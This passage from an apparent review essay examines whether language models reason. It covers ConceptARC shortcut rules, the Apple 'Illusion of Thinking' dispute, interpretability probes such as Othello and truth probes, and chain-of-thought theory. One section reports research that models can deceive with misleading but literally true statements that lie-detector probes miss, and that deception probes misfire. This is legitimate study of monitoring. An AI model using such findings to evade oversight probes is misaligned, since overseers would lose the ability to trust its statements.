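| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
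| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

o3 was slightly more accurate than people. (People's 73% counts first attempts only. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) gives 91% for people and 25% for GPT-4 on the same benchmark.) But about 27% of o3's right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This rule fitted the examples and produced the right grid, although the digits were arbitrary labels for colours.

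The comparison with people is uncertain because almost a fifth of the human rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Without those, about 9% of people's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule. If all the missing and unclear rules were unintended or incorrect, the figure would be 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true gap could be well below 20 points.

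A stated rule is also only indirect evidence of how a model got its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and in the text version 92% to 98% did, depending on the model. This shows that the rules and grids are connected, but not which came first. It also can't distinguish between two rules that lead to the same grid, as "take the middle colour" and Claude's rule did. The rules don't reveal a fixed strategy either. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the items, the rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases.

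In a follow-up experiment that didn't depend on stated rules, Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a harder benchmark of the same type, both with digits and with symbols such as "?" and "&" in their place. Its accuracy was 77% and 81% in two runs with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. A solver that treated the digits only as labels should have done equally well with both. We would expect this drop if the model relied on numerical patterns, but also if it had more practice with grids of digits. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

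The study measures whether models reason with the concepts people use, which is a narrower question than whether they reason. In a puzzle about extracting a repeated pattern, o3 proposed to delete the background, find the shortest repeating unit in each row, do the same for the rows as a whole and keep one copy. Beger and colleagues classified this as unintended, and a person wouldn't describe the task that way. But Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search through intermediate results, so they could count it as a good example of reasoning.

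Someone who defines reasoning by behaviour will want to know whether unintended rules lead to errors on new grids. ConceptARC has only three test grids for each set of examples, so a rule that works by coincidence can easily get all three right. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a generator for such puzzles and used it to make 1,600 new tasks with ten test grids each. The best of the eight openly available reasoning models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the tasks but all ten in only 23%.

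A model that had found the general rule and applied it without mistakes would have solved all ten. For 70% of the tasks, Qwen3.5-27B either had a rule that worked on only some grids, or had the right rule but made mistakes applying it. The scores don't distinguish these explanations, which lead to opposite conclusions about what the model can do.

### Shortcuts in people

People take shortcuts too. Some of the people in Beger and colleagues' comparison got the right grid with an unintended rule, and they might have done so more often if they had been given rows of digits instead of pictures. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but they argue that, whatever the result, others were wrong to take high scores on these digit puzzles as evidence that models reason with humanlike abstractions.

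How much the reply supports the case that models reason depends on how reasoning is defined. Under a behavioural definition, the reply means that people and models should be held to the same standard. If a person who uses an unintended rule on one puzzle in ten still counts as able to reason about the concept, a competency framework has to allow models the same rate, though it could still treat 27% as too high.

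A mechanistic definition lets us judge each answer separately. The person who took a shortcut didn't reason in the intended way about that puzzle, and neither did Claude when it sorted digits. But if the models' stated rules are accurate, all three did reason in the intended way about most of the puzzles they solved. The study is therefore poor support for the claim that these models never reason.

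People may also differ from models in what they do when a shortcut fails. Someone who usually picks the first name in an ordering puzzle out of laziness can read the comparisons properly once they learn that this doesn't always work. Researchers could test whether a model can do the same by telling it that its rule failed on a new grid and seeing whether it finds the intended rule. Whether a model can do this may matter more to someone deciding whether to use it than how often it takes shortcuts.

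### Wrong answers from a system that has the ability

Tests can also miss an ability that the subject has. Infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they don't understand that hidden objects still exist. As Mitchell explains, many later researchers have argued that younger infants do understand this, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it. She gives a similar example from a 2024 study by Hu and Frank. The probabilities that several small language models assigned to sentences showed that the models could tell grammatical ones from ungrammatical ones, but the models did badly when asked to judge the sentences.

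When Beger and colleagues gave the models pictures instead of digits in the ConceptARC study, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. For Gemini, the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put objects in slightly the wrong place. So accuracy on pictures understated the models' grasp of the concepts, whereas accuracy on text overstated it.

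A behavioural definition can allow for such cases by counting success under favourable conditions, as Harding and Sharadin's account does. But then anyone could blame any failure on the conditions, so that excuse needs independent support, such as a correct statement of the rule or success once the obstacle is removed. Much of the argument over a well-known paper from Apple is about whether the models' failures can be excused in this way.

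### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, a group at Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, reported that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles above a certain size. They chose puzzles because they could make them larger without changing the rules, and because a simulator could check every move. There were four kinds:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves $n$ disks of different sizes from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
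- In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space, which takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, $n$ actors and their $n$ agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The group ran 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. They mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same underlying network. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero.

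Two further results seemed more damaging. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote more before answering, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, although they had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. And when the prompt gave the full procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that a model only had to follow it, the collapse still came at about the same puzzle size.

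All of this evidence is behavioural, since it consists of moves and written text. But Shojaee and colleagues draw a conclusion that is partly about mechanism. They say the models lack generalisable problem-solving capabilities for planning and have a "fundamental" limit, and their title suggests that the models only appear to think.

Within days, Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the failures came mostly from the design of the tests. (By his own account, Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing.) He objected that the solutions were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and a 13-disk solution would exceed the token allowance. He also cited a replication in which a model described the pattern, then wrote that it would stop to keep the answer from getting too long. In his view, grading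 this as a failure mistakes a choice not to write out the solution for an inability to solve the puzzle.

Lawsen also found that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had been wrongly marked down for failing to solve those puzzles.

Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised version that dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. Their findings for smaller puzzles remained. Most models failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and eight disks require 255 moves, or about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse came well before the token limit, and suggested that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write.

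That suggestion could explain why a list of legal moves ends too soon, but not why the simulator detected illegal moves early in the list. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40, and with ten disks, within the first 100 of 1,023 moves. On this point, Shojaee and colleagues have the stronger argument.

It doesn't follow that anything changes inside the model at eight disks. Suppose that a model gets each move right with probability $q$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of solving a puzzle with $n$ disks is

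$$q^{\,2^n - 1} .$$

If $q$ is 0.99, the model will solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 8% with eight, and about 3 in 100,000 with ten. The graph would show a collapse, although the model is as good at choosing a move in the largest puzzle as in the smallest. Lawsen makes a similar calculation for tokens, but he rejects it as an argument about the limits of language models because it assumes that they can't detect their limits and adapt.

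Shojaee and colleagues tested a related objection, that the random choice of tokens causes the errors. When DeepSeek-R1 always took its most probable token, it did slightly worse, solving none of the eight-disk puzzles instead of 18%, so random choice doesn't explain the errors. But a model can also rank a wrong move highest, so errors could still accumulate over a long solution.

A constant rate of slips doesn't fit all of the results. A model with $q = 0.99$ would solve about 90% of the 11-move River Crossing puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at these, although it was nearly perfect on the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi. Lawsen argues that length is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require a search. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such a small River Crossing puzzle has a tiny search space, and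 suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training. If they are right, the models' success at the Tower of Hanoi may be partly due to familiarity.

Even with five disks, a model that gets one move in a hundred wrong fails to meet Lawrence and Maasch's requirement of exactness. Broome's account is more tolerant, and even the collapse at eight disks would be compatible with the model following a rule throughout.

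### Writing the program instead of the moves

To separate knowing the solution from writing it out, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, rather than the full list of 32,767 moves. He reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test.

He takes this to show that the models' reasoning is intact and that the demand for a full list hides their knowledge of the algorithm. But the standard program for the Tower of Hanoi appears in many textbooks and websites, so a model could reproduce it from memory. A right answer in this format is open to the same doubt as Claude's right answer about the middle colour. A stronger test would use a puzzle with no published solution, such as a Tower of Hanoi that starts with the disks scattered over all three pegs and has an unusual restriction on moves.

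Shojaee and colleagues raise this doubt when they explain why they didn't let models use programming tools. They compare the models to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already has the answers and is testing what the student understands. Forbidding tools makes sense if the question is whether the model itself carries out the steps. Someone who defines reasoning by use has little reason to forbid them, because a person who needs 32,767 correct moves would do better to get them from software than to have anyone write them out by hand.

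### Re-tests and newer models

Later work has tried to separate the possible causes of failure. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping and varies how the model carries it out. In one condition, the model sees only the current position and produces a single move. In another, it makes as many moves as it can before starting again from the position it has reached. If a model does well one move at a time but badly over a long run of moves, it fails because it loses track, not because it can't choose moves. *Lost in Context* (2026) uses the Tower of Hanoi to study "context anxiety", a term for how models behave under the stress of long texts. This is relevant to Lawsen's suggestion that models stop too soon.

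The drop in how much the models write near the collapse can also be interpreted in more than one way. Shojaee and colleagues see it as a limit on how far extra reasoning can help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which re-examined the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing, suggests that the models implicitly recognised that they couldn't finish and reduced their effort. A person who gives up on a hopeless puzzle does the same, so writing less doesn't by itself show that a system doesn't reason.

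*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the test to nine kinds of puzzle and includes OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. It attributes collapse in the Tower of Hanoi to small errors that compound as each extra disk doubles the length of the solution. This explanation is close to the calculation with $q$. Under this explanation, the puzzle size at which a model fails measures how reliable its individual steps are.

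Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. He said that models "starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". Bubeck was talking about his own employer's products, and the article gives no test results to support his claim. He also said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The results for GPT-5 Pro can't confirm or refute his claim, because that model came before GPT-5.5.

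If a fair re-test confirmed the claim, people with a behavioural definition would have to withdraw the Apple results as evidence against current models. Kambhampati would probably be less impressed. He thinks that the Apple group found the limit of the models' training, and that newer models have extended that limit unevenly but usually still haven't learned the algorithm. His view would be harder to defend if a model also solved large puzzles of a kind it had seen few examples of.

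Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call it reasoning. By that standard, a model that gets 99% of its moves right and can't correct its mistakes is no use for a task of 1,000 moves. The same model might be adequate if it wrote a program for the task and someone checked the program before running it.

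## Whether internal evidence can settle the question

Correct answers about who is tallest can't show whether a model works out the whole order or just eliminates everyone on the shorter side of a comparison, which is an obvious reason to look inside the model. If that worked well enough, researchers might not need thousands of test questions to establish that a model reasons. Some philosophers doubt this because they think interpreting what is found inside a model requires knowing a good deal about how it behaves.

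### The case for starting with behaviour

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue this about beliefs, desires and intentions, and most of the argument carries over to reasoning. They describe a common method for finding beliefs in a model. A researcher lists the features a belief should have: it should usually be true, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across many subjects and guide what the system does. The researcher then looks for an internal state with these features, usually by training a probe on the model's activations.

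States other than belief have the same features. A builder who budgets for the highest price of timber accepts that price for planning purposes, but may not believe timber will cost that much. Like a belief, the assumption guides what the builder does and has to fit with the rest of the plan. One way to tell acceptance from belief is to change what is at stake. The builder would drop the assumption if asked to bet on the price, whereas a belief should change only with the evidence. A probe trained on a list of true and false sentences can't detect this difference, because nothing in the list varies the stakes.

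Reasoning raises a similar problem. Suppose a probe finds a state matching "Ann is taller than Cy" in a model solving the puzzle about Ann, Bob and Cy. The model may form such a state whenever it reads comparisons, or only when the text looks like a puzzle. To find out, the researcher has to put the same comparisons into a story or a long conversation. Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models shifted in both their stated opinions and their choices after reading documents or debating an issue. A state found with a short prompt might likewise be missing after a long conversation.

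Friedman and Duede also draw on a 2017 neuroscience paper by Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish produce weak electric fields to find objects in the dark, and adjust their fields when they meet to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists mapped this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that signals of this kind mostly come from other fish, while prey produce signals that reach only a small part of the body. When they applied these narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed.

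On this view, a researcher should first observe how a model behaves in many kinds of conversation, with different instructions and tools, and then look inside it, guided by hypotheses drawn from that behaviour. Each hypothesis should face severe tests, meaning tests that the model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. Friedman and Duede don't reject internal research, but they think it will provide only part of the answer, and not the largest part.

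### The reply from researchers who look inside

The best reply is that a language model's behaviour is unusually thin evidence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a person's investments can reveal an unstated belief about the stock market, whereas a language model only produces tokens. Asking the model what it believes doesn't help much, because it has learned to give reasonable answers and may never consult its own internal state. Goldstein and Levinstein, whom Friedman and Duede quote, add that researchers have "perfect internal access" to these models. Researchers can record and alter every number in a network, which they can't do with every neuron in a person's brain.

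Both points need qualifying. Many models now run code and send emails, which Friedman and Duede count as behaviour, so there is more behaviour to observe than there was in 2023. And someone with access to every number may still not know what the numbers represent.

The reply is stronger against the charge of fragility. A behavioural test that uses only one wording is fragile too, and researchers can run probes and interventions as well as behavioural tests in stories and long conversations. An intervention can also be a severe test. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas features for California ones, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento", which it almost certainly would not have done if those features had played no part in its answer.

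But "Sacramento" is an output, and researchers who intervene on a model learn whether it uses a state by watching what it does, so internal evidence can't establish reasoning without behavioural evidence. The definition can still be mechanistic, just as a doctor can detect an infection from a fever without thinking that an infection is a fever. Looking inside can also distinguish systems that give the same answers, such as Block's lookup machine and a system that works each answer out, which no behavioural test could do. How much more it can establish depends on how well researchers can interpret what they find.

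### Black and white, or mine and yours

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. When a player encloses a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the enclosed discs to their own colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a small network that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, each written in the form "A4". The network never received the rules or saw a board, and the question was whether it kept track of the board anyway.

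The first probes tried to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, did badly. Non-linear probes did well, but they are small networks themselves, so a sceptic could say that the probe had computed the board state itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probes but relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The best accuracy at any layer was as follows.

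| Labels | Type of probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
| Black, white, empty | Non-linear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

The two sets of labels carry the same information to anyone who knows whose turn it is. But black is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next, so a weighted sum that picks out "mine" can't also pick out black. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be right about 73% of the time, averaged over a 60-move game, which is close to the accuracy of the linear black-and-white probe. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that "mine" and "yours" are also more natural labels for this task, because a player needs only those to work out which moves are legal.

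Nanda and colleagues then changed the activations so that a disc switched from "yours" to "mine", and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors without the change and 0.10 with it, so the network uses this information. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later tested seven language models and concluded that they also learned the board layout.

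Friedman and Duede take the difference between the labels as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. A researcher who tried only the linear probe with black and white could have concluded that the network had no usable picture of the board. A researcher could make the same mistake with ordering puzzles by looking for "Ann is taller than Cy" in a model that stores each person's rank. But the researcher's choice of labels doesn't determine how well they fit, and anyone can repeat the comparison and get the same result. The experiment therefore also shows how to correct a bad choice, though it can't show that a researcher has thought of every label worth trying.

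### Probes for truth that failed on "not"

A probe can also succeed on its original test by tracking something that only correlates with its target. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using a model's activations as it processed sentences about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. They tested each probe on a subject that was not in its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probes for a larger model, Meta's LLaMA 30b. The rebuilt probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

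Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Guessing would have scored 50%, since about half of the negated statements were true. A probe that ignored "not" would have been right about 18% of the time, since it would have misjudged the negation of every statement it had originally judged correctly. These probes seem to have responded to something between truth and, say, how well the other words in the sentence go together. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements only to between 53% and 60%.

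A measure of truth that fails on negated statements is of little use for studying reasoning, where a model may have to move from "Ann is taller than Bob" to "Bob is not taller than Ann". But the failure of those probes didn't show that models have no internal representation of truth. *Truth is Universal* reports a later classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. According to Friedman and Duede, this work found two directions in the activations, one that tracks truth in general and another that depends on whether the statement contains a negation.

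Even a good probe for truth may not measure deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested the opposite case, in which a model says something false or repeats a lie without trying to fool anyone. They applied two existing deception probes, trained on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, to honest responses. The probes classified 87% to 100% of the responses as deceptive when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only" or reciting an actor's line, but less than 36% when it was translating or paraphrasing someone else's lie.

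When the model played a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, one of the two probes labelled 96% of its responses deceptive and the other labelled 4%. Gupta and colleagues caution that these results may not apply to other probes or models. Still, anyone who had trusted either probe because of its score on the original data would have been badly misled when applying it to sarcasm. Researchers found all of these failures by trying the probes in new contexts. That supports Friedman and Duede's demand for variety, though the researchers were varying the conditions of an internal test.

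### One network with thousands of explanations

Interventions are supposed to give better evidence than probes because they show which states a model uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether such evidence picks out a single explanation. They borrowed the statistical term "identifiable" for when only one explanation meets the standard.

They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. XOR is also the last digit of the sum of two binary digits, so it is about the simplest arithmetic there is, but there are still several ways to compute it. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is,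 and to give 1 if either is true.

Because the network was so small, Méloux and colleagues could search it almost exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give all the right answers when the rest is removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation such as "and" or "or". On average, 535.8 interpretations fitted each circuit's activations, making about 45,500 across all 85 circuits.

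They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that act as each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing the neurons always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step. They found 159 perfect matches across the two algorithms, not counting those already covered by a broader match, and each algorithm had some. Someone who tested only one algorithm could have reported flawless evidence from interventions without learning that the other did equally well.

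The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four operations. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but say that someone would have to show why.

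One pragmatic response is that if several explanations all predict what the network will do and allow people to control it, it may not matter which one is true. That is reasonable for an engineer, but less so for someone who defines reasoning by mechanism and wants to know what process is there. Even then, having several explanations matters only if they disagree about the point at issue. If every explanation that fits a model includes a step that combines the two comparisons, a researcher can conclude that the model combines them, even without knowing which neurons do it. But if the model combines the comparisons according to one explanation and only crosses people out according to another, the evidence hasn't settled whether it works out the order.

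A single network may also reach its answer in more than one way. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the Othello network had the whole board right with the layer at which it had the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, it often had the moves right at an earlier layer. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. Yet altering the board representation still changed the predicted moves in these late positions, with only 0.11 errors on average, so the network seems to use both methods.

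Comparing different networks is harder still. Levinstein and Herrmann borrow an image from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who compared speakers of a language to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside. Arithmetic in language models may be an example. Lindsey and colleagues traced two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku that look like a different algorithm from the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B. But some of those heuristics, like the two paths, respond to a range of results or to a last digit, and the two groups used different methods. They may have found different algorithms or described similar ones at different levels of detail.

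### Following a rule and fitting a curve

The XOR network can illustrate how the level of description matters. In the experiments that varied the size of the network, Méloux and colleagues stopped training when the mean squared error fell below 0.001, so a typical output was within about 0.03 of the right answer. For inputs of 0 and 1, such a network might give 0.97 instead of 1. Described by these numbers, the network has fitted a curve through four points, and its answers are only approximately right. But if outputs above 0.5 count as 1 and outputs below 0.5 count as 0, the same network follows the XOR rule without error.

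Both descriptions are true, and which is more useful depends on what someone wants to explain. The rule explains why the network gives the right answer for every pair of binary inputs. It doesn't apply to an input of 0.5, so predicting the output there requires the curve. Similarly, "it combines the comparisons" might explain why a model handles unfamiliar names, but explaining why it makes mistakes when two names share a token might require an account of its activations.

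Lawrence and Maasch require a reasoner to execute each rule exactly. The XOR network does so after rounding but not before, so the requirement has no definite meaning until someone specifies the level at which it applies. For the same reason, "it's only curve-fitting" is a weak objection to the claim that a model reasons, because a network that fits a curve may also be following a rule.

A description in terms of rules has to remain accurate when conditions change, though, so people can't pick any description they like. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment by Vafa and colleagues with models that had learned to predict the paths of planets. The predictions were accurate, but the laws of force that the researchers extracted from the models did not carry over to new physics problems as Newton's law does. Someone who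 assumed that these models followed Newton's law would have correctly predicted their output for familiar orbits but not for new problems.

Most of the rival explanations that Méloux and colleagues found for the XOR network contradicted each other. A difference in level doesn't account for this either. Two accounts of a network can both be right if one describes neurons and the other describes logical steps, but these explanations were all at the same level and were meant to explain the same behaviour.

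### Matching claims to grades of evidence

Since no single kind of evidence is enough for every claim, two proposals from 2026 ask researchers to say which kind they have. Gupta and colleagues wrote theirs for studies of deception and other human-like misbehaviour, but it applies just as well to reasoning. It has three levels:

- Behavioural evidence shows that a model produces a defined behaviour at a certain rate under stated conditions, such as solving 90 of 100 ordering puzzles.
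- Functional evidence shows that the behaviour has a consistent effect in a realistic setting, such as physicians making fewer errors. If the effect is on people, researchers normally have to test it with people.
- Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behaviour happens. It requires interventions, along with tests of other possible explanations.

These levels resemble the behavioural, use-based and mechanistic definitions of reasoning, but the causal level doesn't quite match the mechanistic definition. For Gupta and colleagues, the cause can be a training signal or the wording of a prompt, so researchers can sometimes get causal evidence without looking inside the model. For example, if they move the tallest person's name from first place to second and the model still prints the name that comes first, they have some causal evidence of a shortcut.

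Gupta and colleagues say that the levels depend on the claim and don't have to be established in order. A researcher can identify a narrow mechanism without first showing that it affects any user. They object to claims about mechanism that rest on behaviour alone or on the accuracy of a probe.

Van Duijn and colleagues divide the evidence differently, into what a model does (behavioural), what information its activations contain (representational) and whether the model uses that information (mechanistic). In the Othello study, the probe's 99.6% accuracy is representational evidence and the fall in errors from 2.72 to 0.10 is mechanistic. They consider a capability well supported when all three kinds agree, and Othello is their main example. Even there, the evidence shows only that the network uses a representation of the board. The late positions make it doubtful that the network always works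 out the legal moves from that representation.

They also reviewed how much evidence of each kind exists for language models without tools or other additions.

| Claimed capability | Behavioural | Representational | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding language | Extensive | Growing | Sparse |
| Having a model of the world | Growing | Growing | Growing |
| Tracking other people's beliefs | Extensive | Sparse | Sparse |
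| Self-knowledge | Growing | Sparse | Sparse |
| Consciousness | Sparse | Hardly any | Sparse |

Reasoning has no row of its own. The capability with the best internal evidence is having a model of the world, and that evidence comes only from narrow domains such as board games. One reason for this limit is that researchers need access to a model's parameters, which mostly restricts them to small models and simple tasks. The developers of the largest models can study their internal workings, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to repeat the work.

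They found almost no representational or mechanistic evidence about agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them act. An agent may keep notes, run code and check its own results, so part of any reasoning it does may happen outside the network. A researcher who traced every circuit in the model would still have to find out how the model uses those notes and results.

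## Whether the written chain of thought is the reasoning

When asked who is tallest among Ann, Bob and Cy, a reasoning model often shows a few lines of working before the answer "Ann". These lines, which people naturally call the model's reasoning, have three roles, and each definition of reasoning gives most weight to a different one.

The written chain of thought is an output, just as the answer is. Someone who defines reasoning by behaviour can grade it by checking whether each line follows from the earlier ones, and whether this still holds when the problem has new names or more people.

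The written chain of thought is also part of the computation, because a line such as "Ann is taller than Cy" can affect every token the network generates after it. Under a mechanistic definition, the written lines might be the intermediate results that researchers otherwise have to look for inside the network.

Users can also read the chain of thought as an explanation. It may change the mind of a physician who reads it before accepting the model's diagnosis. On a use-based definition, the text therefore matters even if it did not affect the model's diagnosis.

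A written chain of thought can be a good output and a convincing explanation even if it played no part in producing the answer, as when a pupil copies an answer from a neighbour and then makes up some working. It can also help produce an answer without explaining it to anyone else, as when a pupil depends on scribbled notes that nobody else can read.

### What written steps add to a network

One reason to count the text as part of the reasoning is that writing down partial results lets a model get around the limit set by its fixed number of layers. Suppose five people in a row swap places many times, and the question is who ends up first. A model that writes down the new order after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

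Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that can use information from every earlier token at each layer. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) explain in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A circuit can solve these problems in a fixed number of stages, each of which may perform many operations at once. If a widely accepted conjecture is true, the class excludes both keeping track of the swaps and working out whether a chain of roads connects two towns.

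Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that written steps remove this limit. The more steps a transformer may write, the more problems it can solve. According to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), if the number of steps can grow as a power of the input's length, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P. These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows in the same way.

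*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that the proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simpler machine. The written tokens record that machine's state, so their content is essential, because a wrong record would lead to a wrong next step. But a human reader wouldn't have to understand them, since any consistent code would work.

Later runs of the network can also use activations from earlier positions. But each layer can take in activations only from lower layers, so a result in the top layer can return to the bottom one only as a printed token. A row of dots gives the network more positions to compute in but doesn't carry results back to the bottom layer. A transformer given dots instead of words therefore stays within TC⁰, even if the number of dots grows polynomially with the input's length.

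These are proofs about what a transformer could do with the right parameters. They don't show that training will produce those parameters, or that a model needs written steps for a puzzle as short as the one about Ann, Bob and Cy.

### Simulated reasoning

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, cite Merrill and Sabharwal's result, but their argument is mainly philosophical. They observe that reasoning models imitate a person thinking out loud, and that in doing so the models produce new information, use it in later steps and sometimes correct their own mistakes. Kempt and Lavie understand reasoning as an ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and hold that this ability can be purely behavioural. They conclude that the imitation is itself a form of reasoning.

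Simulated reasoning could be real reasoning, because a simulation of someone adding 36 and 59 does give the sum, whereas a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Kempt and Lavie also point out that people learn much of their reasoning by imitating others, and often use rules of thumb without understanding the principles behind them. Few people reason like Aristotle or Newton, so it would be strange to demand this of a machine.

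Kempt and Lavie accept that simulated reasoning covers only part of what people do. The models lack common sense and experience of the world, and one wrong step can make the later steps wrong. Kempt and Lavie consider the stronger view that the written chain of thought expresses a reasoning process inside the network, but find it implausible for many of the tasks that models already solve. Their argument therefore doesn't require the text to be an accurate report of what happens inside the network.

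Someone who defines reasoning by its mechanism will reject the premise that reasoning can be purely behavioural. The argument also assumes that the model uses what it has written to make progress. If its answers would be the same without the text, the model might still reason in Kempt and Lavie's behavioural sense, but not by thinking out loud.

### The case against calling it reasoning

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Arizona State University for a machine-learning conference, argues that terms such as "reasoning trace" are wishful, have little evidence behind them, give users false confidence and may lead researchers into fruitless work. Kambhampati thinks that reasoning models may work by approximate retrieval.

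They question whether the text leads to the solution in any way that a reader could follow as logic. They consider it beyond dispute that the text improves accuracy, and they don't object to research on how it helps the model. They also allow that some passages may make sense as reasoning, but say that this could be an accident of the training data, so users can't rely on it.

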